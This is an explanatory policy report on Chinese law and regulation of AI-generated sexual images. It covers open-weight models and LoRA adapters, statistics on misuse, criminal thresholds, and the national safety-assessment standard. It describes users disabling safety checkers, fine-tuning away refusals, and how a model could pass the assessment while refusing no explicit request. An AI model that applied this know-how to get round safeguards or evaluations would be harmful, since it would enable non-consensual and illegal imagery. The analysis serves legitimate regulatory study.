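# Controls on sexually explicit AI images in China: the rules, the open models and the observed misuse

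## How open image models and their adapters work, and what counts as a gap

China has one of the world's strictest bans on pornography, and it covers pictures and videos made with artificial intelligence (AI). The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the main rules for companies that offer such tools to the public, ban obscene content. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model, for instance by further training. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that anyone who makes, sells or spreads obscene material with AI faces prosecution if their conduct amounts to a crime, according to the China News Service report *大厂程序员利用AI模型制作淫秽物品牟利 被处有期徒刑* (张, 2026).

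Chinese companies also give away capable image and video models. In February 2025 Alibaba (2025), the e-commerce and cloud company, announced that four versions of its video model Wan2.1 were free to download. Hobbyists were sharing pornographic clips made with it within about 24 hours, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. A year later, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 8,203 videos from one English-language anonymous forum over 41 days for *From Celebrities to Anyone*. Nearly all were AI-made sexual videos of real people, most of whom were not celebrities, and the researchers attributed 66.5% of the 8,203 videos to Wan.

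China imprisons people for selling sexually explicit AI images, yet a popular tool for making them was developed there. Whether this means the controls have failed depends on what each control can restrict, which depends on how the models work.

### How a model learns to make a picture

Developers start with a very large collection of images, each paired with a written description, and clean it before training. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven filtering stages and a second AI model that writes some of the captions. During training, the computer adds random speckle, called noise, to an image, and the model tries to remove it, using the caption as a guide. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights. After enough training, the model can start with pure noise and a line of text and remove a little noise at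 each step until a picture appears.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) credits this method, called diffusion, with the jump in image quality in 2022. Liu (2025) observed in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* that the early steps fix the layout of the picture, while particular layers of the network tie words to regions of the image. Some newer models use a closely related method called flow matching, which also turns noise into a picture gradually.

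What a trained image model has learned about bodies, clothes and poses is spread across billions of numbers, mixed in with everything else it has learned, so it has no stored set of forbidden pictures that a developer could delete.

### Hosted services, open weights and what users add

A company can offer a model as a hosted service or as an open-weight model. With a hosted service, the user types a request into an app or website and the company's computers make the picture, so the company can check the request and the result, refuse, keep records and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can then use and modify the model without oversight or control by its developer.

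A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a hosted model, but copies of an open model already on other people's machines keep working. In April 2025 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, found that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it had published.

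A base model is the model a developer publishes for general use, and a derivative is any altered version of it. Users can make a derivative by fine-tuning the base model, which means training it further on a chosen set of images. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of using cow pictures to train a model for a user who wants better images of livestock. Users can also merge two models, or leave the base model unchanged and add an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes what the model produces.

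Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual method of making an adapter. It freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. The resulting file takes up only a few megabytes, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The larger Wan2.1 models have 14 billion parameters and fill tens of gigabytes. Adapters dominate because hobbyists can make them on home computers, while training a base model takes a company's resources. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that makers had advertised 23,947 image models on eight websites for purposes the sites' policies prohibit or restrict, most of them sexual. Of these models, 22,806 were LoRA adapters.

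Model hubs are websites where people publish and download base models, derivatives and adapters. Hugging Face is a large American one, and Alibaba runs its own, ModelScope. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) starts from the problem that files on hubs circulate before anyone has looked at what they produce. Removing a model from a hub also has limited effect. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that were still available through an archive site after one hub had banned them.

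### Four places where a restriction can sit

The earliest step a developer can take is to remove explicit images from the training data, so that the model never learns to draw them well. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), for example, describes using a classifier to detect and discard inappropriate images. The best natural experiment comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models from the British company Stability AI. The company trained version 1 on loosely filtered web images and took adult content out for version 2. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same three searches for explicit content on a large hub returned at least 179,345 results for version 1, 128 for version 2, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, a successor on which the company seems to have relaxed the filter. These differences are very large, although other changes between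 versions may explain part of them, and users who disliked version 2 could stay with version 1.

A developer's statement that it filtered its data is weaker evidence. Alibaba's technical report for Wan 2.1 devotes one sentence to filtering out explicit content, but the model still became popular for making pornography.

A developer can also adjust the weights after the main training to make the model refuse certain requests or "unlearn" certain content. Like the effects of data filtering, these restrictions remain in the file when others download it, but they are easier to undo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, rates data filtering among the most durable defences available and warns that a few steps of fine-tuning often remove refusals and unlearning.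 Casper and colleagues are more cautious about filtering, which seems to hold up better for whole technical fields than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. It is unclear whether nudity is more like a technical field or a simple tendency.

Software around the model can also filter content, by checking either the request before the model runs or the picture before the user sees it. Users cannot turn off such a filter on a hosted service, but on a home computer they can choose whether to run one. Wang and colleagues found that only 45 of the 1,141 full models in their collection included the standard safety checker, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

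Finally, a model's terms of use can forbid sexual images of real people. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model from the Chinese company Tencent, does so in one bullet point. Kamachee and colleagues found no such clause for Wan. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* page lists version 2.2 under Apache-2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. Even a strict clause does little by itself, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model will seldom learn of a breach.

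Once a model has been downloaded, the developer cannot change any of the four measures in that copy. The data choices and the changes to the weights last until somebody trains over them, and the filter lasts until the user removes it. The licence gives the developer a legal claim, but against people it usually cannot identify. The manner of release is therefore important, because the developer loses this control on publication. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI held back the weights of its language model GLM-5.3 while vetted security partners tested it. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten open video models and found no report of a staged release for any of them, though they read only English-language documents.

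### Three different gaps

People who say China's controls do not work may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

They may mean an enforcement gap, in which an illegal trade continues inside China despite the law. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, for example, sentenced six people to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for running a paid service that generated more than 370,000 still images. Examiners judged over 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 to be obscene, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). A Shanghai appeal court left the sentences unchanged on 3 December 2026. 刘's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026) describes this as the country's first obscenity case against providers of an AI service.

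Convictions show that police and courts reach some offenders, but not how many remain, and a rise in convictions could come from more crime or more policing. Measuring the enforcement gap would require repeated estimates of the trade's size that do not rely on arrests, for instance by sampling what is on sale.

The complaint may instead concern a release gap, which is a difference between a company's filtered service and the weights it publishes. The direct test is to put the same requests to both versions of the same model and compare the refusals. A count of pornographic adapters does not establish this gap, because it does not measure what the hosted version refuses. The hosted version may not be strict either, since hosting allows a company to filter but does not ensure that it will. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* describes a group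 of video services, mostly from Chinese companies, that lacked the most basic safeguards; users needed only a photograph and a sentence. Hosted services outside China can have the same weakness. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that the image editor of Grok, a hosted AI system from the American company xAI, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of its misuse.

The remaining gap is territorial, between rules that apply in China and use abroad. The Chinese central government's Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and let the authorities act against services that come in from outside. They contain no rule for a person in another country who runs a downloaded copy. The relevant evidence is usage on foreign hubs and forums, broken down by base model, like the data Cui and colleagues collected. Their 66.5% figure is a strong sign that a Chinese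 model matters to abuse on that forum, but it does not show that anyone broke a Chinese rule or that the Chinese police failed in their duties. The forum is also anonymous, so some of the people posting may be in China.

In the Yuyao case, the defendants bypassed the built-in limits of a base model that the newspaper did not name, so the case is not evidence of how well any particular Chinese open-weight model resists alteration.

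### Three kinds of explicit content

What counts as misuse also depends on the content. Pornography that consenting adults make, or that shows no real person, is lawful in some countries and banned in others. China bans it, subject to legal categories that need separate discussion, so an adapter for drawing nude fictional adults can be evidence of a crime there and an ordinary hobby product elsewhere. Some hubs, such as the one in 404 Media's report on Wan, have allowed pornographic models but prohibited non-consensual pornography.

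Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. The harm does not depend on a country's attitude to pornography. In a close analysis of 2,000 models built to imitate real people, Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of the targets were women. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers AI-made intimate images, while the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about deepfakes, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes. An adapter that is lawful in itself can still produce an abusive video if a user supplies a stranger's photograph.

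Sexual images of minors are child sexual abuse material, which Africa and colleagues define to include AI-generated images. Consent is irrelevant to such material, and no major hub treats it as a matter of taste.

Statistics often combine these categories. Kamachee and colleagues use all explicit content as a proxy for non-consensual content, which is reasonable for comparing models but would be misleading as a count of victims. Wang and colleagues separate the categories. Of the models they studied, 17,499 offered sexualised poses, 935 imitated real people, and 1,105 placed minors in sexual contexts. One model can fall into several of these groups, and imitating a real person need not be sexual. All three figures also rely on uploaders' descriptions of their own files. These descriptions are hard to check for child abuse material, because generating an image to test a suspicious adapter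 may itself be a crime. Africa and colleagues had to develop their detection method on harmless substitutes, such as adapters trained on ordinary faces of different ages.

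## Deciding whether a generated image is unlawful in China

Whether a sexual image made with AI is unlawful in China depends on four questions: whether it is obscene under the Criminal Law, whether the online content rules forbid it or only discourage it, whether it infringes a real person's rights, and whether it shows a minor. All four need an answer, because an image that is far from obscene can still infringe someone's rights, and selling an explicit image can lead to prison even if it shows no real person.

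### What counts as obscene

Article 367 of the Criminal Law defines obscene material as books, films, recordings, pictures and similar items that explicitly depict sexual acts or openly promote pornography. The definition excludes scientific works on human physiology or medicine, and literary and artistic works of artistic value that contain erotic content. China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) can easily mislead English readers because it translates 淫秽 ("obscene") as "pornographic", which makes the definition circular. The Chinese text also requires the item to be 诲淫性, roughly "liable to incite lust", but sets no standard for judging this.

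In 2004 the country's top court and top prosecution body applied this definition to electronic files. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretation of Some Questions on Concretely Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2004) covers videos, images, articles and messages, and keeps the exceptions for medical knowledge and works of artistic value. The test depends on what a file depicts, not on how somebody made it, so AI images fit the old definition without amendment.

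Whether someone can be imprisoned over an obscene picture depends on what they did with it. Article 363 applies to anyone who makes, copies, publishes, sells or spreads obscene material for profit. Article 364 applies to people who spread it without a profit motive, but only in serious circumstances. Neither article covers a person who generates an obscene picture, shows it to nobody and earns nothing from it. If a company commits either offence, the court fines the company and punishes the managers responsible.

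### How many images make a crime

The 2004 interpretation puts numbers on these offences. Reaching the figure on any one row is enough.

| Measure | Crime, if for profit | "Serious" | "Especially serious" | Crime, if not for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video files | 20 | 100 | 500 | 40 |
| Images, articles or messages | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Actual clicks | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 20,000 |
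| Registered members | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Illegal income (yuan) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 | does not count |
| Prison term | up to 3 years | 3 to 10 years | 10 years to life | up to 2 years |

Courts can also convict a seller who reaches at least half the threshold on two measures, or a non-profit sharer who reaches the seller's threshold on two. Causing "grave consequences" is enough for a conviction at any quantity. The English translation on Stanford University's DigiChina site omits the word "not" from the article on non-profit sharing, so it gives two contradictory thresholds for people seeking profit.

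An image model on a home computer can generate more than 200 pictures in an afternoon, so the number of images is now a poor guide to how much effort or planning went into an offence. Nor does it determine the sentence. In the Yuyao case, the examiners' sample alone contained enough obscene images for the sentencing band that starts at ten years, but every defendant received less than four years.

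Later documents have not added a separate threshold for AI images. A second interpretation, in 2010, halved the for-profit thresholds for material involving children under 14. Under a 2017 reply on cloud storage, courts should consider how far the material had spread and how much the offender had earned, as well as the number of files. Both documents predate today's image generators.

The Supreme People's Court's statement of 7 September 2026 does deal with AI, but its legal form is weaker. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it is a policy document, which guides judges in applying existing law and creates no new law. Most of its 24 provisions concern civil disputes. On crime, the court promises severe punishment for deliberate offences committed with AI, according to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases*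 (2026), but officials presenting the statement stressed that only written law can make an act a crime. The 2004 figures therefore appear to apply unchanged to generated images.

### Sharing without profit

Someone who shares a few obscene images without charging for them is far below the criminal threshold of 400. The police can still act under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, a revised version of which took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets them fine people and detain them for short periods without a trial. According to Yang (2025), in *Experts*, the penalty for spreading obscene information is 10 to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 5,000 yuan (about $710). Less serious cases bring up to five days' detention or a fine of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and content involving minors brings a heavier penalty. Under the text published by the Fujian provincial government, the police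 must appoint an expert if a case depends on a disputed specialist question, and the person can challenge the decision in court.

Lawyers disagree about whether the revision covers private messages. A lawyer quoted in Huanqiu's *明年起向好友发不雅视频就违法?* says it does, and another says that sending a file to one person counts if the sender knew what was in it. Ji Ying, a law professor whom Yang interviewed, says the law targets mass distribution, group sharing and sending to minors, and that punishing exchanges between friends would go against its purpose. She also concedes that the provision doesn't distinguish between public and private communication. The wording therefore favours the broad reading, and the narrow one depends on police choosing not to punish private exchanges.

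Whether purely private generation is unlawful is even less certain. Article 80 of the punishments law also lists making obscene pictures and does not mention profit, so read literally, it could apply to someone who never shared the image.

### Banned, discouraged and labelled content

Lawyer Lei Jiamao told China Daily that much AI-generated sexual content may not meet the criminal definition. He wants stronger administrative penalties for material that is merely provocative (Cao, 2026, *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*). Regulators already have some power over such material. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, brought in rules that divide content into "encouraged", "negative" and "illegal". These terms come from Business Insider, which follows an unofficial translation by Jeremy Daum, who runs China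 Law Translate.

In AppInChina's English text of these rules, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, Article 6 puts obscene and pornographic material on the illegal list, which nobody may publish. Article 7 puts sexual innuendo, sexual provocation and other vulgar content on the negative list. People who produce content have to guard against negative material, but it is not a crime. *Provisions on Ecosystem Governance for Cyber Information and Content* (Mok, 2020) shows that the negative list also includes misleading headlines and gory pictures, which suggests that the rules treat a suggestive pose about as seriously as those.

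The 2023 Measures for generative AI rest on these older bans. In the Chinese central government's English version, Article 4 reads "it is prohibited to generate any content prohibited by laws or administrative regulations" and lists "any violent or obscene content" as an example. Another English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), uses "pornography" instead of "obscene". The Chinese phrase, 淫秽色情, combines the words for obscene and pornographic, so a company cannot safely assume that the ban covers only criminally obscene content.

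Article 4 applies to both users and providers of a service, although the penalty clause deals mainly with providers. Article 9 also gives providers the responsibilities of a content producer, including the duty to guard against negative material. An AI service that generated nothing worse than suggestive images could therefore still be in breach.

The practical duties come from slightly earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for media that AI has generated or altered. These rules, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. They forbid organisations and individuals to use deep synthesis services to make or spread prohibited information. Providers must verify users' identities and review both what users submit and what the system produces. They must also maintain a library of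 features for recognising "illegal and negative" content, and can respond to violations with warnings, restrictions or account closures.

A provider that offers face or voice editing must prompt users to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. This safeguard is weak because the article does not require the provider to check that the person consented.

Labelling is a further duty. The deep synthesis rules already required conspicuous labels on face swaps and similar content, and forbade anyone to remove them. More detailed measures came into force on 1 September 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes them to the CAC and three other agencies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes two kinds of label: a notice that people can see or hear, and a hidden record in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the item. Platforms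 that list apps must check whether an app generates AI content and whether its labelling is complete.

Labelling a banned image as synthetic does not make it lawful. Whether an image is obscene depends on what it depicts, and whether somebody's face may be used depends on consent. The 2023 Measures set out the labelling duty in Article 12 and the content ban in Article 4, and a provider must comply with both. A label might help a defendant answer a charge of deceiving viewers, but the label's hidden record could also help the police identify the service that made the image.

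### Real people and minors

Article 4 of the Measures also protects the civil rights to likeness, reputation, honour and privacy, and the September 2026 guidelines explain how these apply to AI. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that nobody may use AI to create or distribute a recognisable replica of a person without consent. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* adds that doing so infringes the person's rights to their name and portrait. Because the rule covers creation, a victim does not have to show that the picture was obscene, spread widely or made anyone money.

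A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce an infringing image can be liable, and so can a provider that receives a proper complaint and fails to act promptly. Zhao notes that the victim generally has to prove fault. In urgent cases a court can issue an injunction, and Xinhua gives the example of a person whose altered face is being used to spread false sexual claims. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court ordered two companies to apologise to an actress and compensate her after her face appeared on a character in a short drama. Such remedies are much less useful to a victim who cannot find out who made the image.

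The 2004 interpretation imposes heavier punishment when obscene material concretely depicts sexual acts by anyone under 18, and separately when someone sells or sends obscene material to minors. The revised punishments law has a similar rule for cases below the criminal threshold. Article 52 of the Law on the Protection of Minors also forbids possession of obscene or pornographic material about minors, but Articles 363 to 367 of the Criminal Law do not make such possession an offence.

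### Five examples

A nude study in a painterly style is probably lawful, because nudity alone is not a sexual act and the exception for works of artistic value may apply. The style alone would not make an explicit scene lawful, since the exception requires artistic value and anyone can prompt a model for a brushstroke effect. It is uncertain how an examiner would judge the artistic value of an AI-generated image. A cautious platform might remove the study as vulgar anyway, and if the figure has a real person's face, that person must consent.

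An explicit cartoon of an invented adult is probably obscene. The 2004 interpretation lists animation among the files it covers, and the definition does not require a real person. In a case that the authorities announced in April 2026, police in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, detained eight suspects over made-to-order obscene images of comic characters, as Cao reports in the article on calls for tighter curbs. The detentions are not convictions, but they show that the police treat drawings as covered by the law. Selling 200 such cartoons, or earning 10,000 yuan from fewer, would meet the criminal threshold. It is uncertain whether an artistic defence would succeed, though a cartoonist with a serious body of work could raise one more plausibly than a seller who fills orders.

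An image of a clothed adult in a suggestive pose is not obscene, and it is not grounds for detention because the punishments law covers only obscene information. As Ji puts it in Yang's article, "obscene" does not equal "indecent". The image probably belongs on the negative list, so a hosted service should guard against it and a platform may limit or remove it. It is unclear how suggestive the pose or how revealing the clothing can be before a reviewer moves the image to the illegal list.

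Using AI to undress a photograph of a colleague infringes the colleague's portrait rights as soon as the image is made, and probably their privacy too. It may also damage their reputation if people believe the image is real. It is much less clear whether the image is obscene, because a fake nude need not depict a sexual act, and detention for spreading obscene information depends on that classification. The criminal thresholds are also badly suited to this case because they are based on numbers of files, clicks and members, and on amounts of money. A single image sent to an entire office is unlikely to meet them unless a court finds grave consequences.

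A sexualised image of a minor is the most serious of the five. If it depicts a sexual act, it is obscene, and the heavier punishment applies to anyone who sells it or who spreads enough of it to commit an offence. If the child is real, the image may also violate the child's likeness and privacy rights. It is less certain that an image is obscene if it sexualises a child without depicting a sexual act, because prosecutors would have to argue that it openly promotes pornography. It is also unclear from the interpretation whether an invented child counts as a minor for the heavier penalty. These doubts affect the charge and the sentence, but they don't make it lawful for a service to generate the image, because the content rules and the Law on the Protection of Minors both cover more than criminal obscenity.

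### Why the terms are so broad

Several of these answers depend on how an official interprets "obscene" or "vulgar", which critics regard as a defect in the law. An essay in Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, calls the country's pornography laws incomplete and opaque. Ji, who is less critical, told Yang that China has mature standards and procedures for identifying obscene material, but warned of over-enforcement by local police and campaign-style crackdowns. The Yuyao examiners cleared roughly a quarter of their sample, which offers some support for her first point. There is no comparable procedure for identifying "vulgar" material, and a platform that fears the regulator has a strong incentive to remove too much.

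The official justification is public morality. Sixth Tone traces the ban to Article 24 of the constitution, under which the state builds "socialist spiritual civilization", and the CAC presented its 2020 rules as a way to create a positive online environment and protect the public interest. That aim explains why the terms are broad enough to cover material that harms no identifiable person, but not why their boundary isn't clearer. Zhu Wei, a law professor who defended the revised punishments law to Yang as a protection for minors, agreed that it needs to be refined and categorised further.

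*网络时代淫秽物品"诲淫性"之解释* (吴, 2025) proposes replacing the moral test with one of sexual autonomy. Obscene material would then mean works that express coerced sex, which would be criminal if they reached the public, and works whose making or distribution violates somebody's autonomy, which would be criminal even if they reached only a few people. This would reverse the results for two of the examples above. The explicit cartoon of an invented adult would no longer be obscene if the sex it showed was consensual, and the fake nude of a colleague, which the current thresholds barely cover, would become a clear case for prosecution.

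## Who must comply, and the safety test before a service launches

China's content bans cover what an image shows, but only some of the people who help to make it have to satisfy a regulator beforehand. Under Article 2, the central government's 2023 Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering that public a service. The duty to test and file a model therefore depends hardly at all on what the model can do, but on who offers it to whom.

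### From the hosted service to the home user

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers for mainland users has the most duties. Article 22 counts it as a provider whether customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface. It must remove illegal content, correct the model, sign an agreement with registered users, run a complaints channel, and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Article 17 also requires a safety assessment and a filing if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but the number of filings suggests a broad reading. By the end of 2025 companies had filed 748 generative AI services, 446 of them that year, according to China Policy, a newsletter on Chinese policymaking.

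A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover the violation, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

A company that builds its product on another developer's model is also a provider, and Article 7 requires it to use base models from lawful sources. Its paperwork depends on whether it modifies the model. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes a separate procedure, called registration, for services that directly call a model someone else has already filed. Companies had registered 435 applications this way by the end of 2025. Fine-tuning a model seems to require a full filing, because *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), from the Beijing municipal government, lists 109 fine-tuned models among the roughly 200 on file in the capital.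 Only 37 of the 200 were multimodal, meaning they work with more than one kind of content, such as text and images.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, required companies that relied on a third party's base model to use one filed with the regulator. This put indirect pressure on publishers of open weights, because Chinese companies were not supposed to build public services on an unfiled model. The national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has no such clause. Regulators may still expect a filed base model, since Beijing's figures from January 2026 have only two categories, models that companies developed themselves and models fine-tuned from filed ones.

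A developer that publishes weights and runs no service appears to fall outside the Measures. It fits the exclusion in Article 2, and it is not a provider under Article 22, which covers those who use the technology to provide a generation service. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers services through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A regulator could try to argue that "etc." covers published weights, although weights generate nothing until someone runs them.

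The argument for including publishers is stronger under the deep synthesis rules, which bind "technical supporters" as well as service providers. 解 and colleagues explain that supporters must file their algorithms too if they have the same capacity to influence opinion. A developer that helps a particular company run a model inside a public app plausibly counts as a supporter, but it is much less clear that a developer that posts weights for anyone to download does.

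Many developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, both publish weights and run hosted services. They must file the hosted service, but the Measures do not require the published weights to match the version that passed the assessment.

Model hubs in China have duties as platforms. China Policy reports that the CAC's recurring clean-up campaigns (Qinglang, or "clear and bright") now extend to open-source communities. A hub can face penalties if it fails to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic models and datasets. These duties do not include testing models before listing them. A draft standard for open-source model platforms is under review, and its drafters include Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company runs ModelScope. A hub that also lets visitors generate images on its website is offering a service, so the Measures apply in full to that part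 of its business.

The Measures do not require an individual who trains an adapter and uploads it to file anything or meet any other duty, because that person does not provide a generation service. If they start selling images or access to a generator, they become a provider and may also face criminal charges.

The Measures define a user as someone who uses a generative AI service, so a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer does not count as a user. The general laws on obscene material and on other people's likenesses still apply to that person. On a hosted service, the provider must act against users who break the law and report them to the authorities. The 2024 standard required action such as suspension after a user entered illegal or unhealthy requests three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set and announce its own number.

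Article 20 allows the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that reach mainland users without meeting Chinese requirements. App stores can also cut off access. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked Chinese licences (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

Article 2 applies the Measures only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company does not have to file an image service that is open only to customers abroad. Weak safeguards on a Chinese video site aimed at foreigners are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the company broke the Measures.

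### What the assessment measures

A provider that must file has to have its service assessed first. The 2024 standard lets it do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking legality.

The 2025 standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" prefix marks it as formally voluntary, but the standard states that it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to file. Companies that take the test helped to draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the video company Kuaishou, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

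Both versions cover the same 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven other people's rights, and two accuracy and reliability. Obscenity and pornography share one entry with violence in the first group. Unauthorised use of a person's likeness, damage to reputation and invasion of privacy have separate entries in the group on rights, so a fake nude of a real person could count under several headings. Merely vulgar images have no separate entry.

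The table gives the minimum sizes and pass marks in the 2025 standard.

| Check | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | random sample, no size given | no more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | at least 98% clean |
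| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | weekly updates |
| Bank of test questions | 2,000 questions | monthly updates |
| Outputs, checked by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
| Outputs, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | no more than 5% refused |

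The company first samples each source of training data, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and rejects any source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content. The 2024 standard takes the phrase "illegal or unhealthy" from the CAC's 2020 content rules, so it formally covers vulgar material as well as pornography. The company then filters the remaining data and checks a sample of the result. The 2024 version called for 4,000 items from the whole collection, but the 2025 version requires separate samples of text, images, audio and video, so an image service can no longer dilute the sample with a large amount of harmless text.

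Under these pass marks, a collection of a billion images could still pass the software check with 20 million that fall under one of the listed risks. The standard has no separate limit for sexual content, so the number of explicit images among them would depend on the collection.

Companies can use the keyword list to screen both training data and users' requests. The list must contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group. Violence, obscenity and pornography count as one risk, so together they may account for only 200 of 10,000 keywords. A keyword filter can catch an explicit request or caption, but it cannot recognise an explicit picture with an innocent description. The standard also mentions classification models, which can examine the picture itself.

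For the output test, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The company draws 1,000 of these at random, runs them through the model, and counts the outputs that contain none of the 31 risks. A second bank tests whether the model refuses questions it should refuse, and a third tests whether it also refuses questions it should answer. The third bank includes questions on Chinese politics, history and culture, which shows that the drafters had chatbots in mind.

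The standard defines the tested output as what the model produces before any other processing. The 90% pass mark therefore applies to the model without the filter that a hosted service adds. If the filter works, customers should see fewer bad images than the score implies.

The company sends its filing to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes it up to the national office. According to the Guangzhou guide, the CAC then publicly lists the approved service with a filing number. China Policy says apps must display the number and the model's name. The company must repeat its own assessment after any important update.

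Under the 2024 standard, a company can submit a report concluding that its service only "partially" meets the requirements, as long as it explains each failure and how it plans to fix it. The standard does not specify how many failures the regulator will tolerate.

### How many explicit images a passing service could produce

Suppose a company wants to launch an image generator. It draws 1,000 test questions, generates one image for each, and finds that 100 of the images contain a listed risk. The other 900 are clean, so the model scores exactly 90% and passes. If all 100 failures were explicit, the same failure rate over a million similar requests would give:

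1,000,000 × (100 ÷ 1,000) = 100,000 explicit images

This is the highest number consistent with a score of 90%. A real service would normally produce far fewer, because testers write questions to provoke bad outputs, while most customers presumably want ordinary images such as logos or landscapes. A better estimate needs three further numbers: the share of requests that seek explicit images (*q*), the share of those requests for which the model produces one (*f*), and the share of explicit images that the filter catches (*c*).

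Explicit images per million requests = 1,000,000 × *q* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose 1% of customers' requests seek explicit images, the model complies with 10% of these, and the filter catches 90% of the results. Then 100 explicit images per million requests reach customers. If the model always complies and the filter catches only half, the number rises to 5,000. These inputs are invented, but a regulator would need the real figures to make the same estimate. The standard sets no pass mark for *c*, or for *f* on sexual content alone.

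Sexual content has no separate pass mark. Only 50 of the 2,000 questions must deal with violence, obscenity or pornography, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still pass with up to 75 other failures. The refusal test has the same weakness, because only 20 of the 500 questions in its bank must cover this risk. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and the pass mark allows 15 failures. An image model that never refused an explicit request could therefore pass both tests if it did well on everything else.

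A careful company would write many more questions about nudity, and a regulator can ask for the results by category. The standard also requires a model to refuse requests that obviously seek illegal content, whatever its score. But a pass on its own is very weak evidence that a service blocks explicit images.

The score has two smaller problems. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the result by about two percentage points in either direction, so a model with a true rate slightly below 90% may pass. The question bank has to cover every kind of content the model generates, but the standard doesn't specifically call for tests that start from an uploaded photograph, which is the input an undressing tool uses.

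### Copies and adapters that escape the test

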